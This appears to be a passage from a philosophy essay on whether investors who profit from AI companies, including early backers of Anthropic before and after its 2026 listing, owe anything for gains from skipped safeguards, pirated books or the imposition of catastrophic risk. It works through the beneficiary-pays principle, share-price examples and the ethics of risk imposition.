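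Zitek, Giurge and Smith (2023) later ran seven studies of Americans who had gained from bias. They argue that such people often fail to notice the bias in their favor, and that drawing attention to a victim can change this. Shareholders rarely see the people a company has harmed or endangered, so they may be slow to ask whether they have gained from a wrong.

### The search for a reason

The philosopher Thomas Pogge wrote that people in rich countries have a duty not to contribute to or profit from the unjust impoverishment of others. Anwander (2005), in *Contributing and Benefiting*, accepts the duty not to contribute but doubts that there is a separate duty not to profit. His reason is that people who profit from unjust arrangements usually also support them through the actions that bring them the profit, and the harm to the poor comes from that support.

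Anwander allows that people who benefit from harm may have a duty to do something for those who suffer it, but he doubts that we should think of this as compensation. He also mentions the idea that everyone who helped produce a benefit should get a fair share of it. This might explain why someone who makes money with a stolen tool should give back more than the tool. It could also support a claim by writers whose books an AI company used without permission, since their books contributed to the product. But that claim would then rest on their contribution, so writers who had agreed to the use might have it too.

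Psaroudaki (2024) examined three possible grounds for the principle: a duty to oppose injustice, a duty to give up benefits that a wrong caused, and a duty not to sustain harm. She found problems with using any of them to justify a duty that beneficiaries in particular owe to victims.

If condemning the bribe commits Nina to undoing its effects, as Butt argues, it also commits Omar, who has $9,000 to spare too. Lindstad makes this objection to Butt and thinks Barry and Wiens face a similar one. If Nina sustains Tom's loss by keeping her money, Omar seems to do so by keeping his, because either of them could cover Tom's loss.

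The remaining ground for a duty, that a wrong caused the benefit, does single out Nina. But it also singles out people who gained only incidentally from a wrong, such as the man who met his business partner while sheltering from a bomb.

Psaroudaki thinks it is more plausible to derive the principle from a more general one, such as fair play. Knight had already considered this kind of argument, which the philosopher Axel Gosseries illustrates with climate change. If American emissions benefit Europe through trade while Bangladesh suffers most of the damage, Europe is free riding. Knight asks why free riders should owe more than people who got the same benefit without anyone being made worse off. A city has to discourage fare dodgers because its buses can't run without fares, but Nina isn't dodging anything.

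The usual explanations may also imply duties that people do not have. Lippert-Rasmussen (2022) makes this argument in *The Benefits of Injustice and Its Correction*, which Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* summarizes. If Nina undermines her condemnation of the bribe by keeping the money, then Tom must undermine his own condemnation by declining it when she offers it back. Yet nobody thinks that Tom has to accept. Butt could reply that only Tom can waive his claim to the money. That seems right, but it assumes that Tom has a claim against Nina, which the argument from condemnation was supposed to show.

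### People who benefit from what they oppose

Suppose an AI company releases a dangerous model, donations to a small safety charity double in response, and the charity raises its director's salary by $20,000. She gained from the company's wrong, knew she might, and could have worked elsewhere. It would be absurd to tell her to give the money back. She is in the same position as Goode, the anti-smoking campaigner. Unterreiner calls such cases the paradox of the benefiting Samaritan, because some of the greatest beneficiaries of an injustice may be the people most opposed to it.

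Unterreiner faults only people who mean to use the injustice to enrich themselves, a solution that borrows from the doctrine of double effect. Under that doctrine, it can be permissible to cause as a side effect something it would be wrong to aim at. The safety director aims to make AI less dangerous, and her raise is a side effect.

Unterreiner uses a case from Victor Tadros to show that motives can affect what a person owes. A man is about to injure someone badly, and a bystander can prevent this only by first giving the victim a smaller injury. If the bystander does it to protect the victim, he seems to owe nothing. If he does it out of spite, he seems to owe compensation for the same injury. The case is persuasive, but it differs from that of the Goode who celebrated teenage deaths in his diary, because that Goode has not injured anyone.

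The other part of the solution is about what people do with the money. Suppose a lawyer embezzles a trust fund that a mob boss left to his granddaughter, and spends it on vintage cars and a chalet. Unterreiner thinks it is wrong to use such gains for personal enjoyment, but not wrong in itself to seek them out. Embezzling them is a separate wrong. On this view, an investor who buys AI shares to give all her profits to a good enough cause does nothing wrong by benefiting, even though she benefits knowingly and by choice. But if she buys new shares, she may still contribute to the wrongdoing.

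Unterreiner accepts Butt's principle where victims need compensation, so he is not a sceptic, but his examples support the sceptic's case. Two people can gain the same amount from the same wrong, equally voluntarily, and only one of them seems to do anything objectionable, so the gain can't explain the difference.

### Objections that Barry and Kirby answer, and one that remains

Knight also worries that the principle would excuse the rich. If Canada could show that its wealth doesn't come from injustice, the principle would give it no reason to help poor countries. Barry and Kirby answer with an example of two towns on a river. People in the downstream town fall ill, but not because of pollution from the upstream town. The upstream town owes nothing as a polluter, but if it is much richer, it may still have a duty to help. In the same way, showing that someone has not benefited from a wrong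 removes only one possible reason for asking her to pay. This meets the objection, since few defenders of the principle think it is the only source of duties.

Another objection is that there may be no gain to give up. Some white-owned businesses in South Africa said they would have done better without apartheid. Barry and Kirby think they could owe something anyway, because apartheid still brought them profits. On this view, an AI investor could owe something even if a more careful company would have made her richer. But if we don't measure gains in the usual way, by comparing the businesses' profits with what they would have earned otherwise, it is hard to say how much they owe.

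Barry and Kirby also consider wrongs that nobody could have recognized at the time. Villagers upstream catch and store large numbers of fish, with no way of knowing that the river could run out of fish. When it does, the village downstream goes hungry. Barry and Kirby think the upstream villagers should share their stores, and so should descendants who inherited them. This is hard to dispute, but nobody in the story is to blame, so the descendants' gain looks very much like good luck, and Knight would also ask them to share it.

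Barry and Kirby are mainly interested in climate change, where much of the debate continues. Richard (2026), in *Who Bears the Climate Burden?*, asks whether having benefited from excessive past emissions affects what people now owe. Heyward (2021) concludes that the beneficiary-pays principle is superfluous if it only supplements or limits duties based on contribution and on ability to pay. It might still stand alongside them as an independent principle, but its defenders would need to explain why Nina should pay more than Omar, the objection that Barry and Kirby leave unanswered.

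### What a sceptic can still ask of rich investors

A sceptic can still demand a lot from rich investors, beginning with taxes. Butt concedes that a state could treat gains from wrongdoing as one kind of brute luck and redistribute them along with other gains from luck. But investors chose their gambles, and luck egalitarians have usually wanted to correct only for luck that people did not choose. They might therefore ask Nina to share her $9,000 and let a venture investor keep her millions.

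Knight considers a related case. A woman courts a man she dislikes because she hopes for presents, and he gives her a stolen car. Knight says she can't keep it as the winnings of a gamble, because a thief has no right to what he passes on. That reason doesn't apply to someone who lawfully bought shares from their owner. But Knight has since extended his view. According to Duff, in *Leaving Nothing to Chance by Carl Knight*, Knight argues in his 2025 book that the state should also neutralize bad luck from risks people chose to take, such as gambling losses. If the same applies to good luck, his view would cover investors who won their bets.

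The sceptic can defend an ordinary tax on capital gains without any theory of luck. At a rate of 20%, someone who made $10 million from AI shares and someone who made $10 million from soft drink shares would each pay $2 million. The AI investor would owe the same amount whether her company had been reckless or careful.

Duties of aid also remain, and wealthier people owe more. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that beneficiaries of injustice are typically better off than its victims, which can be a reason for them to bear more of the cost. An early backer of an AI company could give away hundreds of millions of dollars without changing how she lives, while a nurse with $40 of gains in her pension owes little or nothing. But the sceptic can't reserve this money for people whom AI companies have harmed or endangered. If it would do more good for children with malaria, it should probably go to them.

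For the sceptic, investors have a special duty to the victims only if they contributed to the wrongdoing. An investor who bought newly issued shares in a reckless company and lost everything would therefore have this duty, while one who bought existing shares and saw them double would not.

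## Whether shareholders benefit from what a company does

Most people who make money from shares get it from other investors. When an early shareholder sells at a profit, the buyer pays her and the company pays nothing. If the company has wronged somebody, she can argue she gained from the buyer's optimism, not from the wrong. If she is right, the beneficiary pays principle doesn't apply to her, even if it applies to the Harvard graduate.

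In *Stakeholder Duties*, Sandbu (2012) defends a position much like hers. Sandbu asks whether shareholders bear more responsibility for a company's wrongs than the bondholders who lend it money, and concludes that financial benefit can't make either group significantly responsible.

### Shares in a burglar's loot

A burglar just out of jail needs money for burglary tools. You could lend it to him at an attractive interest rate, or you could pay for the tools in return for everything he steals, minus a reasonable salary for him. Most people would think you bear some responsibility for the burglaries either way, and one natural explanation is that you stand to profit from them.

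Sandbu then makes the example more like a stock market. The burglar issues certificates that entitle their holders to a share of the loot, and hundreds or thousands of people buy them. You later buy one cent's worth from one of these people. Your cent doesn't help the burglar buy his tools, and you may not want any loot. Perhaps the police have just cracked down on burglary, the certificates have become cheap, and you hope to sell yours at a profit when the crackdown ends. Sandbu thinks you are then in the same position financially as someone who invests in a company that makes burglar alarms.

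Most investors in listed companies resemble the person with the one-cent certificate. They buy shares from other investors and expect to sell them to others, so they gain or lose mainly through changes in the share price rather than payouts from the company. Sandbu accepts that the price depends on the company's profits, and the profits on what it does, but finds the connection "far too roundabout" for investors to count as benefiting from the company's wrongs.

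People who don't own shares can gain from a company's success just as directly as shareholders do. Suppose a bank has lent a company $1 million and pays you $10,000 a year to cover the loss if the company defaults, under a contract called a credit default swap. Like the bank, you do well as long as the company doesn't default. Sandbu finds it absurd to conclude that you are therefore as responsible as the bank for what the company does.

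A defender of the benefit argument could say that shareholders differ from the seller of default insurance because they have a legal claim on the company. Sandbu answers that the argument would then depend only on the legal relationship, not on the benefit.

Sandbu concludes that investors can be responsible for a company's wrongs only if they are complicit in them. On this account, the company's founders authorize its managers to act on their behalf, and everyone who later buys shares takes over the founders' position. Shareholders therefore share responsibility for the wrongs even if they make no money, while bondholders generally are not responsible.

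### Blame for the burglary and money from it

Under the beneficiary pays principle, the Harvard graduate owes something even though she isn't responsible for her father's bribe. Sandbu deliberately doesn't separate blame from a duty to compensate, because he expects the arguments to work in much the same way for both. The philosopher Christopher Kutz objected that in cases such as climate change we don't need to blame investors and can just ask whether they should bear a special share of the costs. Sandbu replied that companies also commit outright wrongs, and that investors still have to decide what to do when no government has decided for them. Both points are true, but they don't show that someone who isn't responsible for a wrong may keep what she gained from it.

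Suppose you sold a bank insurance against a company's default, and the company avoids default by cheating its customers out of $50 million. Without the fraud, you would have had to pay the bank $1 million. It would be absurd to blame you for the fraud, but not to say that you are $1 million better off because of it, or that some of this money should go to the customers if nobody else can repay them. Many people will deny that you should give the customers any of it, but that is a reason to doubt the beneficiary pays principle in general, not to exempt investors in particular.

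The burglar alarms are a harder case because more burglaries mean more sales, yet hardly anyone thinks the alarm company's investors owe the victims part of their profits. Most defenders of the principle would call these gains incidental, since the company earns them by selling protection to frightened people. The loot certificates are different because they have a price only as long as somebody expects loot, and they would be worthless if the burglar retired. Someone who buys them during the crackdown and sells when burglaries resume has made money from the new burglaries, even if she never touches a stolen watch.

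A shareholder who sells her shares can benefit from the company's wrongdoing even though her money comes from another investor. In the same way, a thief profits from his theft when he sells a stolen painting to an unsuspecting collector. A share is a claim to the company's future profits, and if a wrong has made those profits larger, the buyer pays her for the increase.

Sandbu's objection therefore shows that we can't assume a company's conduct produced an investor's profit, but it doesn't rule out that shareholders sometimes gain from what a company does.

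### Backers who cannot easily sell

In a note about bank loans, Sandbu allows, as an exception, that a bank enables what a business goes on to do if it makes the first loan to a business with no other source of money. Sandbu also says that the chance to resell a loan weakens the claim that the lender receives ill-gotten gains, and accepts that the conclusions fail where this isn't so.

Early backers of private AI companies may fit both exceptions to some extent. According to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026), many venture funds stayed out of the early AI companies because they had no revenue and there were no comparable companies. A company with few willing backers depends heavily on each of them. This is a reason to think that the early backers contributed to the company's work, but it isn't evidence of what they gained.

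Resale matters more to how directly an investor gains. Shares in private companies are usually hard to sell, and a venture fund may hold them for years. It can't easily profit from a brief change in investors' mood, as the buyer of cheap loot certificates hopes to do, so its return depends much more on what the company becomes. But the fund usually gets its money in the end by selling to other investors, while a bank that can't resell a loan waits for the borrower to repay it. Sandbu could say that this makes the fund's gain as roundabout as anyone else's, but that is hard to accept. If the burglar's first backer holds half the certificates for five years and then sells them for a fortune, he has gained from the burglar's career about as directly as if he had taken the loot.

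Amazon resembles Sandbu's bank even more closely, because its convertible notes were loans to Anthropic. But an ordinary lender earns the same interest however many houses the burglar robs, while Amazon also stood to gain as Anthropic became more valuable.

### Answering only for tainted gains

Smith (2014) concludes in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* that shareholders are not complicit in what each company does, but do have to answer for gains that came from wrongdoing. This is nearly the opposite of Sandbu's conclusion. The paper is a manuscript from March 2014 and is visibly still a draft.

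Smith argues against Kutz's book *Complicity*, which holds that shareholders must help repair the harm a company causes if the company can't pay for it. Kutz thinks they owe this because they intentionally take part in the company's common project, though he doesn't blame them for buying shares. Each owes in proportion to the shares she holds.

Smith doubts that most shareholders take part in any such project. Index investors don't pick the companies they own, and many pension savers can't choose their fund manager, or even find out what the manager has bought. Other investors buy a share to spread their risks, or because they think they have spotted a pattern in the price. Smith guesses that fewer than a quarter of investors try to evaluate a company's plans. But investors do knowingly take part in the equity market as a whole, which rewards profits however companies make them. Smith therefore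 holds them accountable for any benefits they get from wrongdoing through that market, but not for the acts of particular companies.

Smith applies this to the 2008 financial crisis. Shareholders who had benefited from the banks' wrongdoing would have to compensate taxpayers for the bailouts. No shareholder would owe more than she had gained during the wrongdoing, and the banks and their managers would still owe whatever they already owed.

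Suppose a saver's bank shares rose from $10,000 to $16,000 during the boom, and reckless lending accounted for $4,000 of the rise. She would owe taxpayers up to $4,000. This seems reasonable if she sold at $16,000. But if she held her shares through the crash and they fell to $1,000, she lost far more than she had gained. Under Smith's cap, taken literally, taxpayers could still claim the $4,000, because she did gain it while the wrongdoing lasted. Under the net-benefit cap that Butt defends, she would owe nothing, which seems fairer.

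Taking part in the equity market probably doesn't explain what the saver who sold at the top owes, either. An investor whose shares never rose took part just as much, and Smith would ask nothing of him. The saver owes something because she gained from a wrong, and the beneficiary pays principle is enough to explain that. Sandbu and Smith may then both be right, since shareholders could be answerable for a company's acts only if they are complicit in them and still have to answer for their gains.

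Smith also argues that those gains are hard to measure. Share prices depend on how much a company will earn and on the rate of return that investors demand, and Smith thinks they are more sensitive to the rate of return. If investors want 5% a year, a company that will earn $5 billion every year forever is worth $100 billion. If they become willing to accept 4.9%, it is worth about $102 billion, and its shareholders gain about 2% that doesn't come from anything the company did.

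### Which investor holds the gain

Now suppose that the company's conduct is the only thing that changes. It has a billion shares and is worth $100 billion. It announces that it will skip a safeguard that would have cost $2 billion, and the price of a share rises from $100 to $102. (A rise of the full $2 billion means that investors don't expect the company to pay anything for the danger.) Helen already owned a share. Ivan has $102 to invest and buys a share just after the announcement. If shares ordinarily return 5% a year, including dividends, this is what they have a year later:

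| | If the company had paid for the safeguard | After the company skips it | Gain from skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen, who already owned a share | $105.00 | $107.10 | $2.10 |
| Ivan, who invests $102 afterward | $107.10 | $107.10 | $0 |

Ivan's share entitles him to part of the money the company saved, but he paid full price for that part. If the company had bought the safeguard, he could have spent his $102 on slightly more than one share at $100 and done equally well. Helen made $2 as soon as the price rose. If she sold her share to Ivan, she still has that $2, now in cash.

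In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1975) described the same pattern in government programs that favor an industry. He argued that people in the industry gain when such a program begins, but that the price of entry then rises to include the value of the privilege. A city that limits the number of taxis enriches whoever has a permit at the time. Later drivers pay so much for their permits that they earn only a normal return, although they would lose heavily if the city lifted the limit. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, likewise argues that owners earn only a normal return on assets whose value depends on bad policies.

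Helen gains when investors learn what the company will do, and they may guess it in advance. If they had thought the company equally likely to skip the safeguard or pay for it, the price would already have been $101, and the announcement would have added only a dollar. The other dollar would have gone to whoever held the share when investors started to suspect that the company might skip the safeguard. If a company has a reputation for taking risks, its share price may include the savings from years of wrongs it hasn't committed yet. Most of the gain then goes to people who bought before it had that reputation.

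If wrongs of any kind made Anthropic more valuable before it went public, its founders, early employees and early funds hold most of the gain. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that employees had about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, compared with an offer price of $83. Each of the seven founders now has more than $20 billion. The venture fund Sound Ventures invested $435 million, and its stake is worth about $7 billion. Two other funds, Menlo and Lightspeed, had stakes worth about $25 billion each after the listing, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*.

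They don't owe all of these sums, since most of Anthropic's value presumably comes from products that people want to buy. If skipped safeguards accounted for 2% of Sound Ventures' gain, about $130 million of it would be tainted. Venture funds mostly invest other people's money, so part of that $130 million would belong to the fund's investors, who are typically pension funds, universities and rich families.

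People who bought in the public offering are closer to Ivan. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026) reports that Anthropic had told them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Because this danger was public knowledge, the $83 they paid presumably already reflected much of what the company could earn by taking the risk. They still made money on the first day, but companies often sell new shares for less than the market will pay, and Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford, told *Newsweek* that Anthropic's 17% rise was about average for an American listing. If so, the buyers gained mainly because Anthropic sold its shares cheaply, at the expense of its earlier owners.

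According to Terrats, the price was below $83 by Thanksgiving, a week after the listing, and reached $123.20 a week later. Anthropic's treatment of the public is unlikely to have changed enough in those two weeks to explain much of that movement. Someone who bought at the bottom and sold at the top made a large profit, but probably very little of it came from anything Anthropic did to anyone.

People who save through index funds will become shareholders later still. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds and other products with more than $800 billion follow this index, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites estimates that they will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's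 shares. A nurse with $10,000 in one of these funds would therefore own about $75 of Anthropic. Her fund will pay the market price, so she gains nothing from anything investors already know about. She may have gained a little in another way, though. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, counts Amazon and Google among the investors who did best. Amazon and Google's parent company have been in the Nasdaq-100 for years, so anyone whose fund follows it already owned a small share of their profits.

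Ivan paid the market price, but he will still gain if the company surprises investors next year by skipping another safeguard and its share price rises as a result. The price example also helps him only if his duty depends on having gained. Someone who pays the full price for a stolen car has gained nothing, yet, leaving aside the law on good-faith buyers, many people would think the car still belongs to its owner. Similarly, part of the value of Ivan's share may be unpaid fees that the company owes to writers. Barry and Wiens's point about holding value to which a victim has a claim might then apply to Ivan, even though he paid for everything he has.

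### When the price falls

Suppose a regulator later forces the company to spend $2 billion on the safeguard, and the price falls from $102 to $100. If Helen kept her share, she no longer has a gain to give up. If she had already sold it to Ivan, she still has her $2 gain, and he has lost $2. Any duty to give up the gain must therefore stay with Helen when she sells the share, rather than pass to Ivan.

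When the company pays, whoever owns the shares at the time bears the cost. The Cato Institute's *Missing link between insider trading securities fraud* describes this happening when a company conceals bad news from investors and later has to compensate those who bought at the inflated price. People who sold during the fraud keep a windfall.

American regulators have struggled with this problem too. In 1989 the SEC, which polices the country's stock markets, asked Congress for the power to fine companies. It said it should seek such fines only where a violation had improperly benefited shareholders, and that it would consider how much the company's shareholders had changed since the violation. Mondaq's *SEC announces factors influencing assessment of monetary penalties against corporations* summarizes a 2006 policy statement, under which a fine was more likely if the violation had benefited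 the company, for instance by reducing its expenses. Skipping a safeguard reduces expenses, but Helen may have sold her share before the fine and left Ivan to pay. Savarese and Carlin report that SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar called the policy "fatally flawed", and that the SEC's chair said it was not binding.

Ivan's loss may not be unfair to him, because he could have known the regulator might step in. Cato Institute's *Should taxi medallion owners be compensated* argues that the price of a taxi permit already reflected the chance that the city would end the privilege, which made a permit "like a fairly priced lottery ticket".

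The comparison with a lottery ticket also shows that Ivan can gain after all. Suppose investors think there is a one-in-four chance that the regulator will force the company to install the safeguard. Skipping it is worth only $1.50 a share, so Ivan pays $101.50. If the regulator acts, the price falls to $100 and he loses $1.50. If it becomes clear that the regulator never will, the price rises to $102 and he makes 50 cents. On average he does no better than other investors, but three times out of four he comes out ahead because the company got away with skipping the safeguard. In that case, he has 50 cents to give up and Helen has $1.50.

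A disaster would be much worse for Ivan than intervention by a regulator. If skipping the safeguard leads to an accident that bankrupts the company, his share is worth nothing, and so is Helen's if she kept it. The victims' losses would then be largest just when the current shareholders had no gains left to give up. Any remaining gains would belong to people who had sold before the accident, some of them perhaps years before.

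## Whether gains from risky development are gains from a wrong

Helen made $2 when her company skipped a safeguard, but nobody has come to harm, and perhaps nobody ever will. Philosophers developed the beneficiary pays principle from cases where a victim had already lost something, such as Vera's rent money or a place at Harvard. It isn't obvious what Helen could owe to people who have lost nothing.

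Shareholders who profit because an AI company pirated books gain from a wrong that is already complete. But the harm that worries critics most, a catastrophe that kills millions of people or everyone, hasn't happened. If AI companies are already wronging people in connection with such a catastrophe, they must be doing it by exposing them to the risk.

### The taxi driver at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to rise for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and nobody sane would agree.

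Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release a model called GPT-5. The passengers know the odds, while nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model will lead to catastrophe. The possible harms and benefits are also far larger for AI. And the driver asks his passengers first, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks all these differences make Altman's duty of restraint stricter than the driver's. It is doubtful that the larger stakes do, since a technology that might cure diseases can justify more risk than saving five minutes can, but his point about consent is harder to rebut.

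OpenAI's release of GPT-5 may have wronged people by exposing them to risk without their consent, even though no catastrophe followed. Similarly, if a driver makes a dangerous jump without asking his passengers, they have a serious complaint even if he lands safely.

Häggström doesn't demand that AI companies eliminate all risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but he hesitates to condemn a company on that calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us name the highest chance of extinction we would accept for the sake of AI, and put his own figure at 2%. Häggström names no figure, but he thinks the present risk is well above 10% and that developers must show it is small before they release anything. He also warns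 against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because 35 releases that each carried a 2% chance of extinction would together make extinction more likely than survival.

Giving each person a veto would stop almost any large project, so Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Häggström writes that going ahead without such consent "seems like an injustice against all of us", even if no catastrophe follows, because the companies would still transform everyone's work and society. If this is right, the wrong is complete as soon as a company goes ahead, whatever the outcome. But the gain from this wrong is hard to measure, because nobody knows how much less Helen's shares would be worth if the company had waited for an election.

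### Wronging people without harming them

A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thinks the gunman has violated the sleeper's rights without harming him. No amount of pleasure could justify pulling the trigger, a bystander could use force to stop him, and a court could rightly punish him.

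It is much harder to say which risks violate a right. Making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. A rule that only risks above some limit, say 1 in 500,000, violate anyone's rights would permit making toast, but it would also permit some versions of what the gunman does. Suppose he picks his revolver at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The chance of a death is then 1 in 600,000, which is below the limit, but it would still be wrong for him to pull the trigger.

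A limit on the risk to each person also gives strange results when many people share the danger. In an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. If he uses the pond, his one neighbor faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he uses the river, a million people downstream each face a 1 in a million chance. The limit would forbid the pond and permit the river, although dumping the chemical in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

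Some AI dangers are like the river. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals, for example, would injure a few people out of many. But the catastrophe that Häggström fears would kill everyone, so a 2% chance of it gives each person a 2% chance of death, which is ten thousand times the limit of 1 in 500,000.

McCarthy thinks every risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can make this permissible. Martin Smith objects that a wish for toast would then outweigh other people's rights, which makes rights seem very weak. Smith's own solution depends on how abnormal the harm would be, not only how probable. If a gun goes off in Russian roulette, this needs no special explanation, because any chamber might have come up. If someone's toast burns down the house next door, people look for a faulty wire. An AI catastrophe might be more like the gunshot, since developers have warned for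 years that they could lose control of their systems.

It also matters whether the sleeper has lost anything, because compensation is measured by what someone has lost. Some philosophers hold that risk is itself a harm, for instance because it frustrates people's preferences or limits their autonomy. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, argues that this is true only in a narrow range of cases, so harm can't be the general explanation of why it is wrong to put people at risk. McCarthy goes further than most. According to Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, McCarthy thinks we can owe people compensation for putting them at risk even if we do them no harm.

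Suppose a friend had bet the gunman $1,000 that he wouldn't pull the trigger, and the gunman gave his winnings to a nephew who knew nothing about it. If the sleeper has no loss to make good, Butt's argument gives the nephew no duty. Goodin and Barry would still say he should give up the $1,000. Their view is more convincing here than in the case of the ten Harvard graduates whose bribes displaced nobody. The gunman wronged a particular person, who can fairly say that the money came from gambling with his life.

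### The case that nobody is being wronged

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing AI that far surpasses human abilities is more like "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like playing Russian roulette. Everyone now alive will die of something, and very capable AI might postpone this for a long time. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and would have 400 if the technology turned out well. Even with a 50% chance that it kills her at once, she would live another 200 years on average. Bostrom uses much more detailed models and concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

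*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist. In the forum version, Bostrom adds that judging which timing is best all things considered would require weighing other important factors.

Bostrom's comparison is partly right, because the sleeper gets nothing out of the game while the public may get a great deal out of AI, and people have less to complain about when a risk serves their own interests. But a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* makes a related objection to any theory that simply adds up advantages and dangers. On such a theory, it makes no moral difference whether someone takes a risk themselves or imposes it on someone else. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

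AI companies can also say that they obey the law and should have to pay only after they have caused harm. Weil reports in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when California was considering a bill on advanced AI, Anthropic wrote to lawmakers in favor of "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Lawful conduct can still be wrong, as it was for businesses that profited from apartheid. But a law can also show that the public has accepted a risk. In 1957 the US Congress capped what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. Investors in nuclear power gained from the cap, but elected representatives had openly decided that the public should carry the rest of the risk. Häggström complains that voters have never had a proper chance to make such a decision about AI.

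A company could add that nobody has stated a right against risk that forbids its work but permits everyday activities such as making toast. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks this problem "seems fatal" to such a right unless someone can say how much risk is too much. This is a real difficulty for the theory, but people can see that Russian roulette is wrong without knowing exactly where the limit is.

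The people who run AI companies would die in the catastrophe too. This may clear them of callousness, but it doesn't give them permission to risk other people's lives. The taxi driver would also die in the crash, and his passengers could still object.

People also disagree widely about the size of the danger. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, and a tenth of them put it at 25% or more. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's *AI going rogue?* (2026) examines the unstated assumptions behind such fears. Others suspect that the warnings serve the companies' own interests. In TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, Davi Ottenheimer of the data company Inrupt calls OpenAI's decision to warn people about ChatGPT and release it anyway "little more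 than a cynical ploy". In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco companies that sowed doubt about the dangers of smoking, but writes that the AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks".

If Ottenheimer and Kayser-Bril are right, the companies may be misleading the public, but that is a different wrong from gambling with everyone's lives. If the size of the danger is unknown, the companies have a much weaker defense. A man who has good reason to think his revolver is a toy may be innocent when he pulls the trigger, but a man who has no idea how many bullets are in his revolver is not. An investor who can't tell which man the companies resemble could give up part of her gain in proportion to her doubt, as Goodin and Barry suggest for the graduate who suspects a bribe.

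### Doing without a wrong

The dispute over whether the companies are wronging anyone may last for years, so it would help if the principle could apply even when no one has done wrong. In 2014 Butt sketched how it might. Someone can cause a loss without being at fault, for instance because they don't know what their actions will do, and other people can gain from it. Butt suggests that some past greenhouse gas emissions may fit this description. Bad luck can also lead to one person's loss and another's gain. Butt thinks that keeping the gain might be wrong in these cases too, though the reasons for giving it up are weaker.

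They also need a different basis. Butt's main argument starts from condemning an injustice, and a landslide isn't an injustice. The extended argument starts from regret that someone has suffered an unexpected loss through no fault of their own. Butt thinks there is some tension in regretting such a loss while refusing to give up a gain that obviously came from it.

Suppose an AI company takes every reasonable precaution, but its system still fails in a way nobody could have foreseen and leaves a city without power for a week. Investors who grew rich from that system might have some reason to help the city even though nobody did anything wrong. But they would have no such reason before the power failed. Butt's extension no longer requires a wrong, but it still requires a loss, and people who are merely in danger haven't lost anything yet.

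The climate debate offers more help, because it is partly about paying for prevention. In *Give it up for climate change*, Page (2012) defends a version of the beneficiary pays principle, on which the states that benefit most from the activities behind climate change should bear more of the cost of policies to prevent or manage it. In a paper on deforestation, Page argues that rich states should pay much of the cost of preserving forests in poorer ones, because the citizens of rich states have gained so much from industries that contributed to climate change. A country that pays to save a forest is using gains from a dangerous activity to reduce the danger, rather than compensating anyone for damage. People who profit from AI would be doing the same if they paid for safety work.

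Carbon dioxide from a factory that closed in 1950 is still warming the planet, so the old gain is physically connected to the present danger. The comparison with AI is weaker because a model that a company retired last year without incident may have left no danger behind, unless it hurried the company's rivals into taking risks of their own. But AI investors have less of an excuse than early industrialists, who didn't know what their emissions would do. Anthropic told its investors in its prospectus that catastrophe was possible.

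Heyward's worry that the climate principle may be superfluous applies to AI too. In 2022 Persson and Hedlund took five principles from the climate debate (effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability) and asked what each would imply about who should steer AI in a good direction. Benefit was not among them. Desert needed the most adjustment, because in the climate debate it usually means that those who caused the damage should repair it, while the worst dangers of AI lie in the future. Their version of desert therefore assigns more responsibility to people who are creating risks or the potential for future benefits, whether or not any harm or good has followed.

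If creating a risk can make someone responsible before anyone gets hurt, perhaps profiting from it can too, but Persson and Hedlund's argument doesn't show this. Their revised principle applies to people who develop AI or put it to use, not to someone who bought old shares from a departing engineer. They also argue that responsibility must come with matching influence. Many AI investors already have a lot of say over the technology, and they could reasonably ask for more if they had to help steer it because they had profited from it.

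### What a careful company would have paid

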